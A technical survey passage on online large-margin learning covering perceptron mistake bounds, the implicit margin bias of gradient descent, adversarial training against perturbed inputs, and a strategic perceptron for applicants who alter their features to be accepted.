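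Moran and colleagues point out that Crammer and colleagues gave no guarantee for the final margin, but their argument implies one. Each update moves w closer to v/γ, which has length 1/γ and satisfies every constraint. Since w starts at zero, it never gets farther than 1/γ from v/γ, so its length is at most 2/γ. An example with a score of 1 − s is therefore at least (1 − s)γ/2 from the boundary. Repeated passes through a finite training set thus give at least half the best margin in the limit. On A and B, the learner stops after two updates with 99 percent of the best margin.

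When labels can be wrong, forcing the score up to 1 can cause a very large step on a single bad label. Crammer and colleagues offer two gentler versions. PA-I caps the multiplier ℓ/‖x‖² at a constant C, and PA-II adds 1/(2C) to its denominator. With C = 1/R², PA-I makes at most R²/ρ² + 2L₁ mistakes, where L₁ is the total hinge loss of any comparator with target margin ρ. For R = 1, ρ = 0.1 and L₁ = 9, this bound is 118 mistakes, close to the perceptron's bound of 117.

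The next table compares the guarantees for separable inputs of length 1 with γ = 0.1. For learners that let the user choose what fraction of the best margin to reach, the target is 90 percent. Where a proof bounds only the number of updates, the same bound applies to mistakes.

| Learner | What it must know | Mistakes, at most | Updates, at most | Guaranteed share of the best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
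| Perceptron | nothing | 100 | 100 | none |
| Perceptron with β = R² | R | 112 | 300 | 1/3 |
| Perceptron with a fixed distance | γ | 4,232 | 4,232 | 90% |
| ALMA | nothing | 72,276 | 72,276 | 90% |
| Passive-aggressive | nothing | 100 | no limit | half, in the limit |
| Aggressive ROMMA | nothing | 100 | no limit | all, in the limit |
| Full problem each round | all past examples | 100 | one per distinct example | all |

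### Solving the full problem, or three points of it

The perceptron's limit of 100 mistakes is the best possible in high dimension, so no learner in the table has a smaller one. But on easier data, solving the maximum-margin problem can avoid many mistakes. *Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2025) compares re-solving that problem each round with a shortcut that stores only two points.

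The shortcut stores one point for each class, as an estimate of where the two convex hulls come closest, and puts the boundary midway between the two points. When a new positive example is misclassified or too close to the boundary, the learner draws a line segment from the stored positive point to the example, and replaces the stored positive point with the point on that segment closest to the stored negative point. It handles negative examples the same way. Each update involves only three points and takes time proportional to the number of features.

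The mistake bound doesn't depend on how far the data lie from the origin. Let D be the greatest distance between two examples of the same class, and let γ be the best margin with an offset. If D is less than γ, both the full method and the shortcut make at most two mistakes. For larger D, the bound is of order (D/γ)²·log(D/γ). The perceptron's bound depends on R, which can be large even when the classes are compact. For example, the perceptron can make about 5,000 mistakes on just three points, (100, 1) with label +1, and (100, −1) and (100.02, −1) with label −1.

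Ho-Nguyen and colleagues also tested the learners on the Adult data set of census records, which they processed to make it separable with a best margin of 1. The first three columns of numbers describe one pass through 35,508 examples when the best boundary passes through the origin. The last column shows the mistakes when it doesn't. PUMMA extends ROMMA to rules with an offset.

| Learner | Mistakes | Final margin | Seconds | Mistakes when the best boundary misses the origin |
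|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem each round | 4 | 1.00 | 76.56 | 4 |
| Three-point shortcut | 6 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 6 |
| PUMMA | 9 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Aggressive ROMMA | 11 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 2,643 |
| ROMMA | 38 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 4,114 |
| ALMA | 53 | not yet separating | 0.07 | 174 |
| Perceptron | 59 | not yet separating | 0.07 | 52 |

The shortcut gives up 16 percent of the margin and runs about 700 times faster. Aggressive learners also made fewer mistakes here than cautious ones, which update only on mistakes. A cautious version of the shortcut made 21 mistakes.

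### Gradient descent drifts towards the widest margin

All the learners so far get a large margin by testing for one. Gradient descent on the logistic loss has no such test. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), and each step of size η adds

η·yx/(1 + e^(y(w·x)))

to w for every example in the training set. Because each step uses the whole set, this is not an online learner and has no mistake bound. Still, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data the direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. Implicit bias means a preference like this one, which comes from the optimisation method and not from the stated objective.

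The reason is the multiplier 1/(1 + e^(y(w·x))). The perceptron's multiplier is 1 after a mistake and 0 otherwise, so it stops learning once every prediction is right, but the logistic multiplier is never zero. Lengthening a separating w always reduces the loss, so no finite w minimises it and the length grows without limit. As it grows, the nearest examples increasingly dominate the updates. An example at distance 1 from the boundary has about e^‖w‖ times the influence of one at distance 2. In the limit, the direction of w is built only from the nearest examples, as it is for the maximum-margin classifier.

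The loss function matters for the same reason. If the loss fell only like a power of the score, the ratio of the two influences would stay bounded, and the farther example would continue to affect the solution. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove convergence to the maximum margin for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power, and show that this convergence fails for losses with heavier tails.

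With steps of size 1 on A and B, w is close to (ln t + 0.3, 0.7) after t steps. The first weight keeps growing while the second levels off, so w turns slowly towards (1, 0).

| Steps | Total loss | Angle to the maximum-margin direction | Share of the best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10⁻³ | 5.5° | 96.7% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁶ | 2.8° | 98.4% |
| 10¹² | about 10⁻¹² | 1.4° | 99.2% |

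Halving the angle requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues describe this convergence as logarithmic in the convergence of the loss, and use its slowness to explain why training can remain useful long after the training error reaches zero. Training can help even while the loss on held-out data rises, since that rise can come from lengthening w, which makes every remaining error more confident and increases its loss. For the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues improve the rate to (log t)/√t by lengthening the steps as the gradients shrink.

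Other optimisers favour other margins. Suppose the only training input is (2, 1) with label +1. Gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1), the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry changes both weights equally and moves along (1, 1), which gives the input the highest score of any weight vector whose largest entry is 1. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, reduces to this sign rule when its running averages are switched off. With the averages on, the weights can move by different amounts, so this example does not establish how the full algorithm behaves.

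Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices. It orthogonalises each update, so the update stretches all the directions it acts on by the same factor. Muon corresponds to measuring a matrix by its spectral norm, the most that it can stretch any vector of length 1. Gradient descent corresponds to the Frobenius norm, the Euclidean length of all the entries taken together. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) analyses Muon's bias, meaning the kind of margin it favours, when there are more than two classes. With exact orthogonalisation, Muon maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when Muon loses that bias, so the kind of margin it favours can depend on details of the algorithm as well as on the loss.

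## Does the bound survive an adversary who moves the inputs?

Suppose an adversary can move every input by up to ε in any direction after seeing the current rule. If ε is smaller than the margin γ, the perceptron's mistake bound is still finite, but it rises from R²/γ² to (R + ε)²/(γ − ε)². If ε reaches γ, no learner has a guarantee. The same formula applies when the learner sees the true inputs but must correctly classify every point within ε of them.

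Here R and γ describe the inputs before the adversary moves them, and a move never changes the true label. This adversary wants only to cause mistakes. People who alter their features to win a favourable decision are more predictable, and a learner can cope with them even if they can move farther than the margin.

### Seeing only the moved inputs

Suppose the learner never sees a true input x, only the moved input x′. Let v be the unit vector that separates the true inputs with margin γ. The move x′ − x has length at most ε, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it changes v's score by at most ε:

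y(v·x′) = y(v·x) + y(v·(x′ − x)) ≥ γ − ε.

The moved input also has length at most R + ε. The moved inputs therefore form a sequence with radius at most R + ε that v separates with margin at least γ − ε. The perceptron's theorem covers every such sequence, including one that an adversary builds in response to the learner's weights, so the perceptron makes at most

(R + ε)²/(γ − ε)²

mistakes. It doesn't need to know ε. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, use the same inequality to show that altered training examples stay separable.

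No deterministic learner can do much better in high dimension. The adversary can simulate such a learner beforehand to find all the labels, and therefore v. It then shows the perpendicular inputs from the lower bound for unmoved inputs, and places each true input ε farther from v's boundary than the one shown. The true inputs have length R and margin γ if the number of inputs is (R² + ε² − 2εγ)/(γ − ε)². The table uses R = 1 and γ = 0.1.

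| Perturbation size ε | Remaining margin γ − ε | Forced on every deterministic learner | Perceptron, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 123 | 125 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 397 | 441 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 9,901 | 11,881 |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 990,001 | 1,207,801 |

Any other mistake bound that holds for arbitrary separable sequences changes in the same way. In 10 dimensions, the mistake bound for the vote by volume rises only from 34 to 44 when ε = 0.05.

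If an adversary moves inputs only occasionally, the number of mistakes stays bounded even when the moves are larger than the margin. Moving an input by some distance adds at most that distance divided by γ to v's hinge loss, so the hinge-loss bounds apply. If the adversary moves ten inputs by 0.2 each, twice the margin, the total loss is at most 20 and the perceptron makes at most 181 mistakes. *Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (2010) describes an earlier result of this kind for Winnow, whose bound depends on the sum of all the adversary's changes.

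### When the adversary can reach the boundary

For any number s, the rule (1, 0) separates the true inputs (γ, s), with label +1, and (−γ, s), with label −1, with margin γ. If ε is at least γ, the adversary can move both inputs to (0, s), so the learner sees the same input in every round. If a coin toss decides which example comes next, any learner is wrong half the time on average. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can make it wrong every time by choosing the label it didn't predict.

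This argument also applies to nonlinear rules. Any rule gives (0, s) a single label, so it is wrong for one of the two examples. Seeing the true inputs therefore doesn't help a learner that must correctly classify every point within ε of them.

Some data sets are less vulnerable than this pair. The points A = (1, 3) with label +1 and B = (−1, 0.3) with label −1 have margin 1 for rules through the origin. They are 3.36 apart, so an adversary can make them coincide only if ε is at least 1.68. If ε = 1, the adversary can move them to (0, 3) and (0, 0.3), which a rule with an offset can separate but a rule through the origin cannot. For a fixed kind of linear rule, the margin is the exact threshold for separability. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, note that every altered version of a data set stays separable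 if ε is below the margin, and that some altered version is inseparable if ε is above it.

### Training on the worst-case point

Now suppose the learner does see the true input x and its label after each round, but has to classify every point within ε of x correctly. Call it a robust mistake if the current rule gets any of these points wrong. The worst of them lies straight towards the boundary, or farther beyond it if x is already on the wrong side:

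x − yεw/‖w‖.

If the adversary can move x by a distance of at most ε, the worst-case input has signed score y(w·x) − ε‖w‖. The learner therefore makes a robust mistake exactly when x is on the wrong side of the boundary or within ε of it.

After a robust mistake, Charles and colleagues' version of the perceptron adds the worst-case point, multiplied by its label, in place of the true input. The new weight vector is

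w + yx − εw/‖w‖.

If w = 0, there is no worst direction and the learner adds yx. The learner is an ordinary perceptron running on moved inputs, since each worst-case point is within ε of a true input and the current rule misclassifies it. The proof for moved inputs therefore applies, and the learner makes at most (R + ε)²/(γ − ε)² robust mistakes. Charles and colleagues prove this bound directly for R = 1. If the learner cycles through a finite training set until it needs no more updates, its final margin exceeds ε.

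A more careful count lowers the limit. The first update raises w·v by at least γ, and every later one by at least γ − ε, so w stays longer than ε from the first update on. Each later update then raises ‖w‖² by at most R² − ε², because an input that lies farther on the wrong side makes the new vector shorter. Combining the two growth rates gives at most (R² + ε² − 2εγ)/(γ − ε)² robust mistakes, or 397 instead of 441 for ε = 0.05.

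On A and B with ε = 0.5, the learner adds A to its weight vector, then updates twice on B and stops at about (2.52, 1.54). Its margin is 0.70, compared with 0.03 for the plain perceptron.

The updates never end if ε is too large, as with the fixed-distance perceptron. That perceptron updates under the same condition but adds the true input. For ε = 0.09, it makes at most 4,232 updates, less than half the limit of 9,901 that the more careful count gives here.

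### How fast adversarial training reaches a margin

This perceptron is a simple case of adversarial training, a common defence for neural networks. The trainer repeatedly finds the most damaging small change to each training example under the current model, then trains on the changed examples.

The number of rounds needed to reach a large margin depends heavily on the update rule. Charles and colleagues prove that if the trainer keeps all the altered examples after each round and may pick any classifier that correctly classifies both them and the originals, it can keep picking classifiers with a small margin for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension. This can happen even with only two training examples, γv with label +1 and −γv with label −1, because high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far from one another, and the altered examples produced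 against one bad direction needn't rule out the next. The perceptron solves the same problem with one update, which makes w a multiple of v.

Gradient steps also avoid the exponential delay. Charles and colleagues show that if each step follows the gradient of the logistic loss at the worst-case points, the margin reaches ε after a number of steps polynomial in the number of examples and in 1/(γ − ε). Ordinary gradient descent can take far longer from a bad starting point. Suppose the only example is (1, 0) with label +1, the weights start at (0, 10) and the step size is 1. Ordinary gradient descent takes about 900 million steps to reach a margin of 0.9, while adversarial training with ε = 0.9 takes 13. Ordinary gradient descent only increases the first weight, by less and less each step, while adversarial training also shrinks the second. Starting from zero weights, both methods need only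 one step.

In Charles and colleagues' experiments on the Iris data set of flower measurements, adversarial training quickly reached a margin of ε. After that, the margin grew much more slowly.

Li and colleagues set ε just below γ, with a gap that shrinks as the planned number of steps T grows, and showed that the weights then approach the maximum-margin direction with an error of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. This choice of ε requires knowing γ. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size achieves only 1/log T, but it is a slow form of ordinary training. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, obtained a margin shortfall of order (log n)/T for n examples with normalised gradient steps, and (log n)/T² with an accelerated method. These rates match the best known for training on unaltered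 data, so in the linear case neither adversarial nor ordinary training is proven to be faster when both use good step sizes.

### Small changes to many features

So far ε has limited the Euclidean length of a move. In image classification, researchers often limit the change to each pixel instead, and let the adversary change all the pixels at once. The adversary then lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε (or the reverse, if the label is −1). The signed score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a rule is safe on x exactly when

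y(w·x)/(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) > ε.

Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* that the relevant margin against an adversary who moves the inputs is the score divided by the dual norm of w. The dual norm is the most that an input change of size 1 can alter the score. For Euclidean changes, it is the ordinary length of w.

The two margins can favour very different rules. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use an input with one large feature and many tiny ones. One such input is x = (2, 0.001, …, 0.001), with a million tiny features and label +1. The squared length of x is 5, so the Euclidean maximum-margin direction is x itself, with margin √5, about 2.24. This rule's score on x is 5, of which the tiny features contribute 1. Its absolute weights add up to 1,002, of which the tiny features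 contribute 1,000, so a change of 0.005 in every feature can flip the prediction. The rule (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores the tiny features, has a Euclidean margin of 2 but withstands any change below 2 per feature.

A change of 0.005 in each feature has a Euclidean length of 5, which exceeds the Euclidean margin. Learning is still possible, because a rule that uses only one feature is affected only by the change in that feature. Suppose every true input is either x or −x, with the matching label. After the changes, the comparator (1, 0, …, 0) still has a margin of 1.995, and no input is longer than 7.24. The ordinary perceptron therefore makes at most 13 mistakes.

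If the adversary can change each feature by up to 1, the perceptron's mistake bound rises to about a million, because the altered input vectors can be very long. A p-norm perceptron, with p set to twice the natural logarithm of the number of features, makes at most 651 mistakes. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) takes the general form of this bound from Gentile. If no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, an efficient learner makes at most on the order of (log d)/(γ − ε)² robust mistakes, where d is the number of features, γ is the margin for per-feature changes, and ε is the most the adversary can change each feature.

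Gradient-based adversarial training can be slow under such changes. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any constant step size and any fixed training set that is separable under the adversary's changes, the direction of the weights converges to that of the rule with the widest Euclidean margin on the altered inputs. The error falls like (ln ln t)/(ln t) after t steps, and they give a data set on which it falls no faster. But for any number of steps T, they can add enough tiny features to the data to keep the loss on the worst-case inputs above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size. The weights on these features keep overshooting zero, and the adversary exploits all of them at once.

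### Robust rules from noisy labels

When the labels are correct, a method from Montasser and colleagues finds a robust linear rule in polynomial time for many kinds of change to the inputs. It needs only a procedure that tests whether a point is a permitted alteration of x and, if it isn't, finds a hyperplane that separates it from the permitted ones. Even checking efficiently whether a given rule is robust on one example requires an approximate version of that procedure.

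The learner also handles labels that flip at random with a fixed probability η below one half, for input changes measured in any p-norm. If the true rule withstands changes of size γ, the learner finds a rule whose error rate against the noisy labels is at most slightly above η, even after changes of size γ/2. The same guarantee holds with any fixed fraction below 1 in place of the half. The method minimises a hinge loss whose slope stays slightly negative past the margin, which compensates for the flipped labels.

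Arbitrary wrong labels are much harder, and here the mistake bound reappears in the running time. Diakonikolas and colleagues start with an online learner that makes at most M robust mistakes on correctly labelled data, and proceed as follows:

1. Run the learner on a list of examples, which is empty at first.
2. Find the training examples on which its current rule is not robustly correct, and add one of them to the list at random.
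3. Repeat, stopping at random or after about M additions.

If the current rule is noticeably worse than the best one, some of its errors must be on examples that the best rule gets right. Picking one of its errors at random therefore has a reasonable chance of finding such an example, and about M successful picks in a row are enough. Such a run is rare, so the procedure has to be repeated a number of times exponential in M. For any chosen δ > 0, it then finds a rule whose robust error on the training set is at most 1 + δ times the best possible, where the learner's error is measured under slightly smaller input changes than the best rule's.

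For Euclidean changes and inputs of length at most 1, M is of order 1/γ² if the learner may give up a fixed fraction of the margin. The running time is exponential in 1/γ² but polynomial in the dimension d. For changes per feature, M also has a factor of log d, so the running time grows like d raised to a power of order 1/γ². Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of approximate logic problems, no algorithm that outputs a linear rule can substantially improve this exponent when the fraction given up is small.

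The problem is easier when the distribution doesn't concentrate too many inputs near any hyperplane. For such distributions, *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) shows that adversarial training on the logistic loss has robust error of order √OPT when the adversary's changes are limited in Euclidean length, where OPT is the smallest robust error of any linear rule. A non-convex loss improves this to order OPT. When the limit applies to each feature separately, both guarantees get worse as the dimension grows.

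### Beyond linear rules

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, finds the exact optimal number of mistakes for any class of rules and any known set of permitted changes to the inputs. In each round the learner sees a changed input, predicts its label and then sees the true input and label. The result assumes that some rule in the class is correct on every permitted change of every true input.

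In each round, the adversary picks two possible true inputs with opposite labels whose permitted alterations overlap, shows the learner a point in the overlap, and then reveals whichever input makes the prediction wrong. It can continue as long as some rule remains robustly correct on every input revealed so far. The optimal mistake bound is the greatest number of such rounds the adversary can guarantee, whatever the learner predicts. For linear rules in the plane, that number is infinite unless the margin exceeds ε by some fixed amount, because the adversary can keep halving the arc of rules that are still robustly correct.

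If no rule is perfect, the mistakes Ashkezari's learner makes over T rounds exceed the best rule's robust errors by at most on the order of √(LT), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the optimal mistake bound. If the learner knows only that the permitted changes follow one of finitely many patterns, the bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of patterns. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* also compares a learner with the best rule's error under worst-case changes, but counts the learner's mistakes on unaltered inputs. The comparison applies to any class of rules and any measure of distance.

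When examples are instead drawn independently from one distribution, and some rule in the class is perfectly robust, an adversary increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, whatever changes it may make to the inputs. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that, for a class of VC dimension D, on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/a examples are enough to get robust error at most a with probability 1 − δ. Montasser independently proved the same result slightly earlier. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains a robust rule on every subset of the examples and combines the rules by vote, so its final rule may lie outside the original class. A practical version uses only a sample of the subsets.

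This result measures difficulty by VC dimension, which for linear rules grows with the number of features. A guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of features still weakens as the adversary reduces the margin. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, online-to-batch conversion of the 441-mistake bound gives an expected robust error of at most 4.4 percent after 10,000 examples, compared with a bound of 1 percent on ordinary error without an adversary.

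## How can a perceptron learn from people who alter their features to be accepted?

People who want a loan, a job or a college place often find out what the decision rule rewards and adjust their applications to fit. The ordinary perceptron can then make mistakes forever, even if some linear rule would judge everyone correctly. In *The Strategic Perceptron*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2021) fix this problem by raising the acceptance threshold and correcting some of the inputs before adding them to the weights. Their learner makes at most (R + α)²/γ² mistakes, where α is the greatest distance people are willing to move their features. The bound holds even if α is much larger than the margin γ, whereas an adversary who can make arbitrary moves of that size can force any learner to keep making mistakes.

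### The model

Each round has four steps:

1. The learner publishes its current rule.
2. A person with true features x sees the rule and presents features x′, which may differ from x.
3. The learner accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) the person on the basis of x′.
4. The learner sees the person's true label and may change its rule.

A strategic agent gains 1 from being accepted and 0 from being rejected, and loses c for each unit of distance they move their features. They therefore never move farther than α = 1/c, the manipulation reach. An agent whom the rule would otherwise reject moves to the nearest acceptable point if it is within α. Agents who would be accepted anyway, or who are farther than α from acceptance, leave their features unchanged.

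With Euclidean costs, people who alter their features move straight towards the boundary, in the direction of w, and stop when they reach it. A score exactly at the threshold therefore counts as positive in this model. A person exactly α away is indifferent between staying and moving, and Ahmadi and colleagues assume that they move.

The true label goes with a person's true features, and altering the features doesn't change it. Coaching that raises a test score without improving the applicant's ability fits this model, but studying that makes the applicant better at the job doesn't. The radius R and the margin γ are also defined on the true features, which the learner may never see.

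The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) traces the online version of this problem to a 2018 paper by Dong and colleagues. In that paper, agents want as high a score as possible, whether or not it gets them accepted, so a small change in the rule changes their behaviour only a little. Here, agents change their features only to be accepted, so a small change in the rule can change their behaviour abruptly. If α = 0.5, a person 0.49 from acceptance moves the whole way, while a person 0.51 from it doesn't move at all.

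The learner could see people's unaltered features by rejecting everyone for a while, since nobody would then have a reason to change them. But the sequence is arbitrary, so the people who arrive during that period may be nothing like those who come later.

### How the ordinary perceptron fails

Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with three people and α = 0.5. A = (−1, 0) and C = (−0.5, −1) have label −1, and B = (0, −1) has label +1. A arrives first, then B and C alternate.

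| Round | Person | True label | Features shown | Decision | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −1 | (−1, 0) | accept | (1, 0) |
| 2 | B | +1 | (0, −1) | accept | (1, 0) |
| 3 | C | −1 | (0, −1) | accept | (1, 1) |
| 4 | B | +1 | (0, −1) | reject | (1, 0) |
| 5 | C | −1 | (0, −1) | accept | (1, 1) |

When w = (1, 0), C is 0.5 from the boundary and moves to B's position, (0, −1). The perceptron wrongly accepts C and subtracts (0, −1) from its weights. Under the new weights (1, 1), B is about 0.71 from the boundary, too far to move. The perceptron wrongly rejects B and adds (0, −1) back. Rounds 4 and 5 then repeat forever, and every decision from round 3 on is wrong.

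The true features are separable, with a margin of 1/√17, or about 0.24. But in the features shown, the same point appears with both labels, so they are not separable and the perceptron's theorem doesn't apply. Some rules would still judge all three people correctly. Under the weights (1, 0.5), for example, B is 0.45 from the boundary and moves across it, while A and C are each 0.89 away and stay where they are.

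Learning an offset through a constant extra feature doesn't prevent such cycles. Suppose the people at (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0) have label −1, the person at (1, 0) has label +1, and α is again 0.5. If the person at (−1, 0) arrives once and the other two then alternate, starting with the positive one, the perceptron switches forever between accepting people whose first feature is at least 1 and accepting nobody. A threshold of 1.2 on the first feature would classify all three correctly, because the positive person can reach it and the others can't.

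### Raising the threshold

The first repair is to accept a person only if

w·x′/‖w‖ ≥ α,

so the boundary of acceptance lies at distance α beyond the hyperplane w·x = 0. People whose true features are already that far out pass without moving. Those between the hyperplane and the acceptance boundary have at most α to go, so they move and pass. Those on the negative side of the hyperplane would have to move farther than α, so they stay put and fail. The learner therefore accepts exactly the people whose true score w·x is zero or more. Its decisions are those that w would make, with a threshold of zero, if it could see everyone's true features.

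Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, prove the same result for costs measured in any norm. If a linear rule classifies everyone correctly by their true features, it also classifies them correctly by their altered features once its threshold rises by the most that a move of size α can add to the score. In their model, acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so α = 2/c. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) keeps the raised threshold of 1/c in a version of the algorithm for noisy labels.

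A raised threshold is not enough, because the learner still has to find a good w from altered features. Keep A = (−1, 0) with label −1, and add N = (0.2, 1) with label −1 and P = (1, 1) with label +1. Let α = 1. After a mistake on A, w = (1, 0), and the learner accepts anyone whose first feature is at least 1. N moves to (1, 1) and is accepted. If the learner subtracts these altered features, w becomes (0, −1). It then rejects P, who is too far from acceptance to move, and adds (1, 1), which returns w to (1, 0). If N and P keep alternating, the learner is wrong in every round, although the true features are separable with a margin of 0.34.

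### Surrogate points

The second repair changes the update. Under the raised threshold, every altered input lies exactly on the acceptance boundary, because nobody moves farther than necessary. The learner knows that everyone who moves does so along w, but not how far, and the distance can be anything from 0 to α.

The learner only has to allow for this uncertainty after one kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Are the features shown the true ones? | Point that the learner uses |
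|---|---|---|
| Rejects a positive person | yes | x′, added to w |
| Accepts a negative person beyond the acceptance boundary | yes | x′, subtracted from w |
| Accepts a negative person exactly on the acceptance boundary | perhaps not | x′ − αw/‖w‖, subtracted from w |

In the last case, the learner moves the point straight back by the full reach α, to the hyperplane w·x = 0. The resulting surrogate point stands in for the hidden true features. It is usually wrong as an estimate, because the person may have moved less than α or not at all. In the first two cases, the surrogate is the point shown. We write x̃ for the surrogate in all three cases.

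The complete algorithm is short:

1. Start with w = 0 and accept everyone. Nobody has a reason to alter anything yet, so the first mistake is on a negative person who shows true features. Subtract those features from w.
2. From then on, accept x′ if w·x′/‖w‖ ≥ α.
3. After a mistake on a person with label y, replace w by w + yx̃.

In the example with N and P, N appears at (1, 1), and the learner moves the point back by 1 to (0, 1). Subtracting this surrogate from w = (1, 0) gives (1, −1), which classifies all three people correctly. The learner makes two mistakes in total.

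In Ahmadi and colleagues' example, the new learner makes only one mistake, on A. It then accepts anyone whose first feature is at least 0.5. B raises that feature from 0 to 0.5 and is accepted. C would have to raise it by 1, so C doesn't and is rejected. B ends up no better off, because the burden of changing the feature exactly equals the benefit of acceptance.

### Why the mistakes stop

Let v be a unit vector that separates the true features with margin γ, so that y(v·x) ≥ γ for everyone. The perceptron's proof requires two facts about each point x̃ that the learner uses after a mistake: the current w doesn't put x̃ strictly on the correct side, so y(w·x̃) ≤ 0, and v classifies x̃ correctly with margin γ, so y(v·x̃) ≥ γ.

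The first fact follows from the table. The learner rejects a positive person only if their score, w·x, is negative. A negative person beyond the acceptance boundary has a positive score, and a surrogate that the learner has pulled back scores exactly zero.

The second fact is immediate if the point shown is the true one. Otherwise, suppose that a negative person moved by some unknown distance β between 0 and α, so that x′ = x + βw/‖w‖. Pulling x′ back by α gives

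x̃ = x − (α − β)w/‖w‖,

and therefore

v·x̃ = v·x − (α − β)(v·w)/‖w‖.

If v·w is not negative, the last term can only lower the score, so v·x̃ ≤ v·x ≤ −γ. The surrogate therefore keeps the full margin even if the learner pulls the point back too far, because the extra distance only moves it deeper into the negative side of v. Pulling back by less than β could lose some of the margin, so the learner assumes the longest possible move.

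We still need to show that v·w is never negative. After the first mistake, w = −x for a negative person, so v·w ≥ γ. As long as v·w is not negative, the next surrogate has margin γ, so the next update raises v·w by at least γ. By induction, v·w never becomes negative and every later surrogate has margin γ.

The rest is the perceptron's own proof. After M mistakes, v·w ≥ Mγ. No surrogate is longer than R + α, so ‖w‖² ≤ M(R + α)². Since v·w ≤ ‖w‖,

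M ≤ (R + α)²/γ².

With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the bound is 225 mistakes, compared with 100 for the perceptron when nobody alters their features.

In fact, the limit of 100 still holds. A surrogate that the learner has pulled back lies on the hyperplane w·x = 0, and it differs from the true x only by a multiple of w. It is therefore the point of the hyperplane closest to x, and it can't be farther from the origin than x is. In the other two cases, the learner uses x itself. No surrogate is longer than R, and the same proof gives

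M ≤ R²/γ².

For Euclidean costs and a known reach, people's alterations thus don't raise the perceptron's mistake bound at all.

As with unaltered data, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes in high dimension. The adversary can again send people whose true features are at right angles to one another. The published rule determines how each person will respond and whether they will be accepted, so the adversary can declare the opposite label every time.

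### Why the reach may exceed the margin

An adversary who can move inputs by γ or more in any direction defeats every learner by moving the positive input (γ, s) and the negative input (−γ, s) to the same point.

Strategic agents with the same two sets of true features behave differently. Suppose that w points along the first axis, that agents can move up to α, where α is at least γ, and that the threshold for acceptance is α past the hyperplane. The positive person starts γ past the hyperplane, so they move α − γ and are accepted. The negative person would need to move α + γ, which is too far, so they don't move. Both want to be accepted and can move equally far, so their moves preserve the difference between them. If agents can move farther, the threshold rises by the same amount and the decisions don't change.

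Two people with opposite labels can still end up at the same point, as N and P did at (1, 1). This happens only if the current w gives both of them a non-negative true score, so w is wrong about the negative one. The learner then makes a mistake, and updating on its surrogate brings w closer to a correct rule. The learner can make at most R²/γ² such mistakes. The arbitrary adversary, by contrast, can make the points coincide whatever w is.

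Chen, Liu and Podimata also studied agents who can move a limited distance, but did not assume a fixed model of what the agents want. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee takes the worst case over all such moves, so it can become arbitrarily weak when the altered points are inseparable.

The stronger result depends on the assumption that people know the current rule, want to be accepted, and make whatever change gets them accepted with the least effort, as long as acceptance is worth that effort.

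### Costs that differ between features

Euclidean costs suit actions that change several features at once. In other settings, each feature has its own action and price, as when an applicant can pay for test coaching or for help with an essay. Ahmadi and colleagues model this with weighted ℓ1 costs, which add up c_i times the change in feature i over all features. A person who spends the whole value of acceptance on feature i changes it by α_i = 1/c_i.

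The most efficient way to raise the score is now to change only the feature with the largest α_i w_i. Suppose w = (3, 1), and people can raise the first feature by up to 0.2 or the second by up to 1. Changing the first adds at most 0.6 to the score and changing the second adds up to 1, so everyone changes the second feature even though its weight is smaller.

This causes two problems for the surrogate points. If two features are equally attractive to alter, the learner can't tell which one a person has altered. The direction of the move may also conflict with v. If w has a negative weight on a feature that should count in a person's favour, people may lower that feature to be accepted. Pulling their points back then raises the feature and moves the surrogate towards the positive side.

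Ahmadi and colleagues assume that v has no negative weights, which means that larger values are never worse. This is plausible for many features in hiring, admissions and lending, once each is defined in the right direction. Their learner then works as follows:

1. It accepts a person if w·x′ ≥ α_i w_i, where i is the most attractive feature to alter.
2. After wrongly accepting a negative person exactly on this boundary, it lowers feature i by α_i to form the surrogate point.
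3. After each update, it sets any negative weights to zero.
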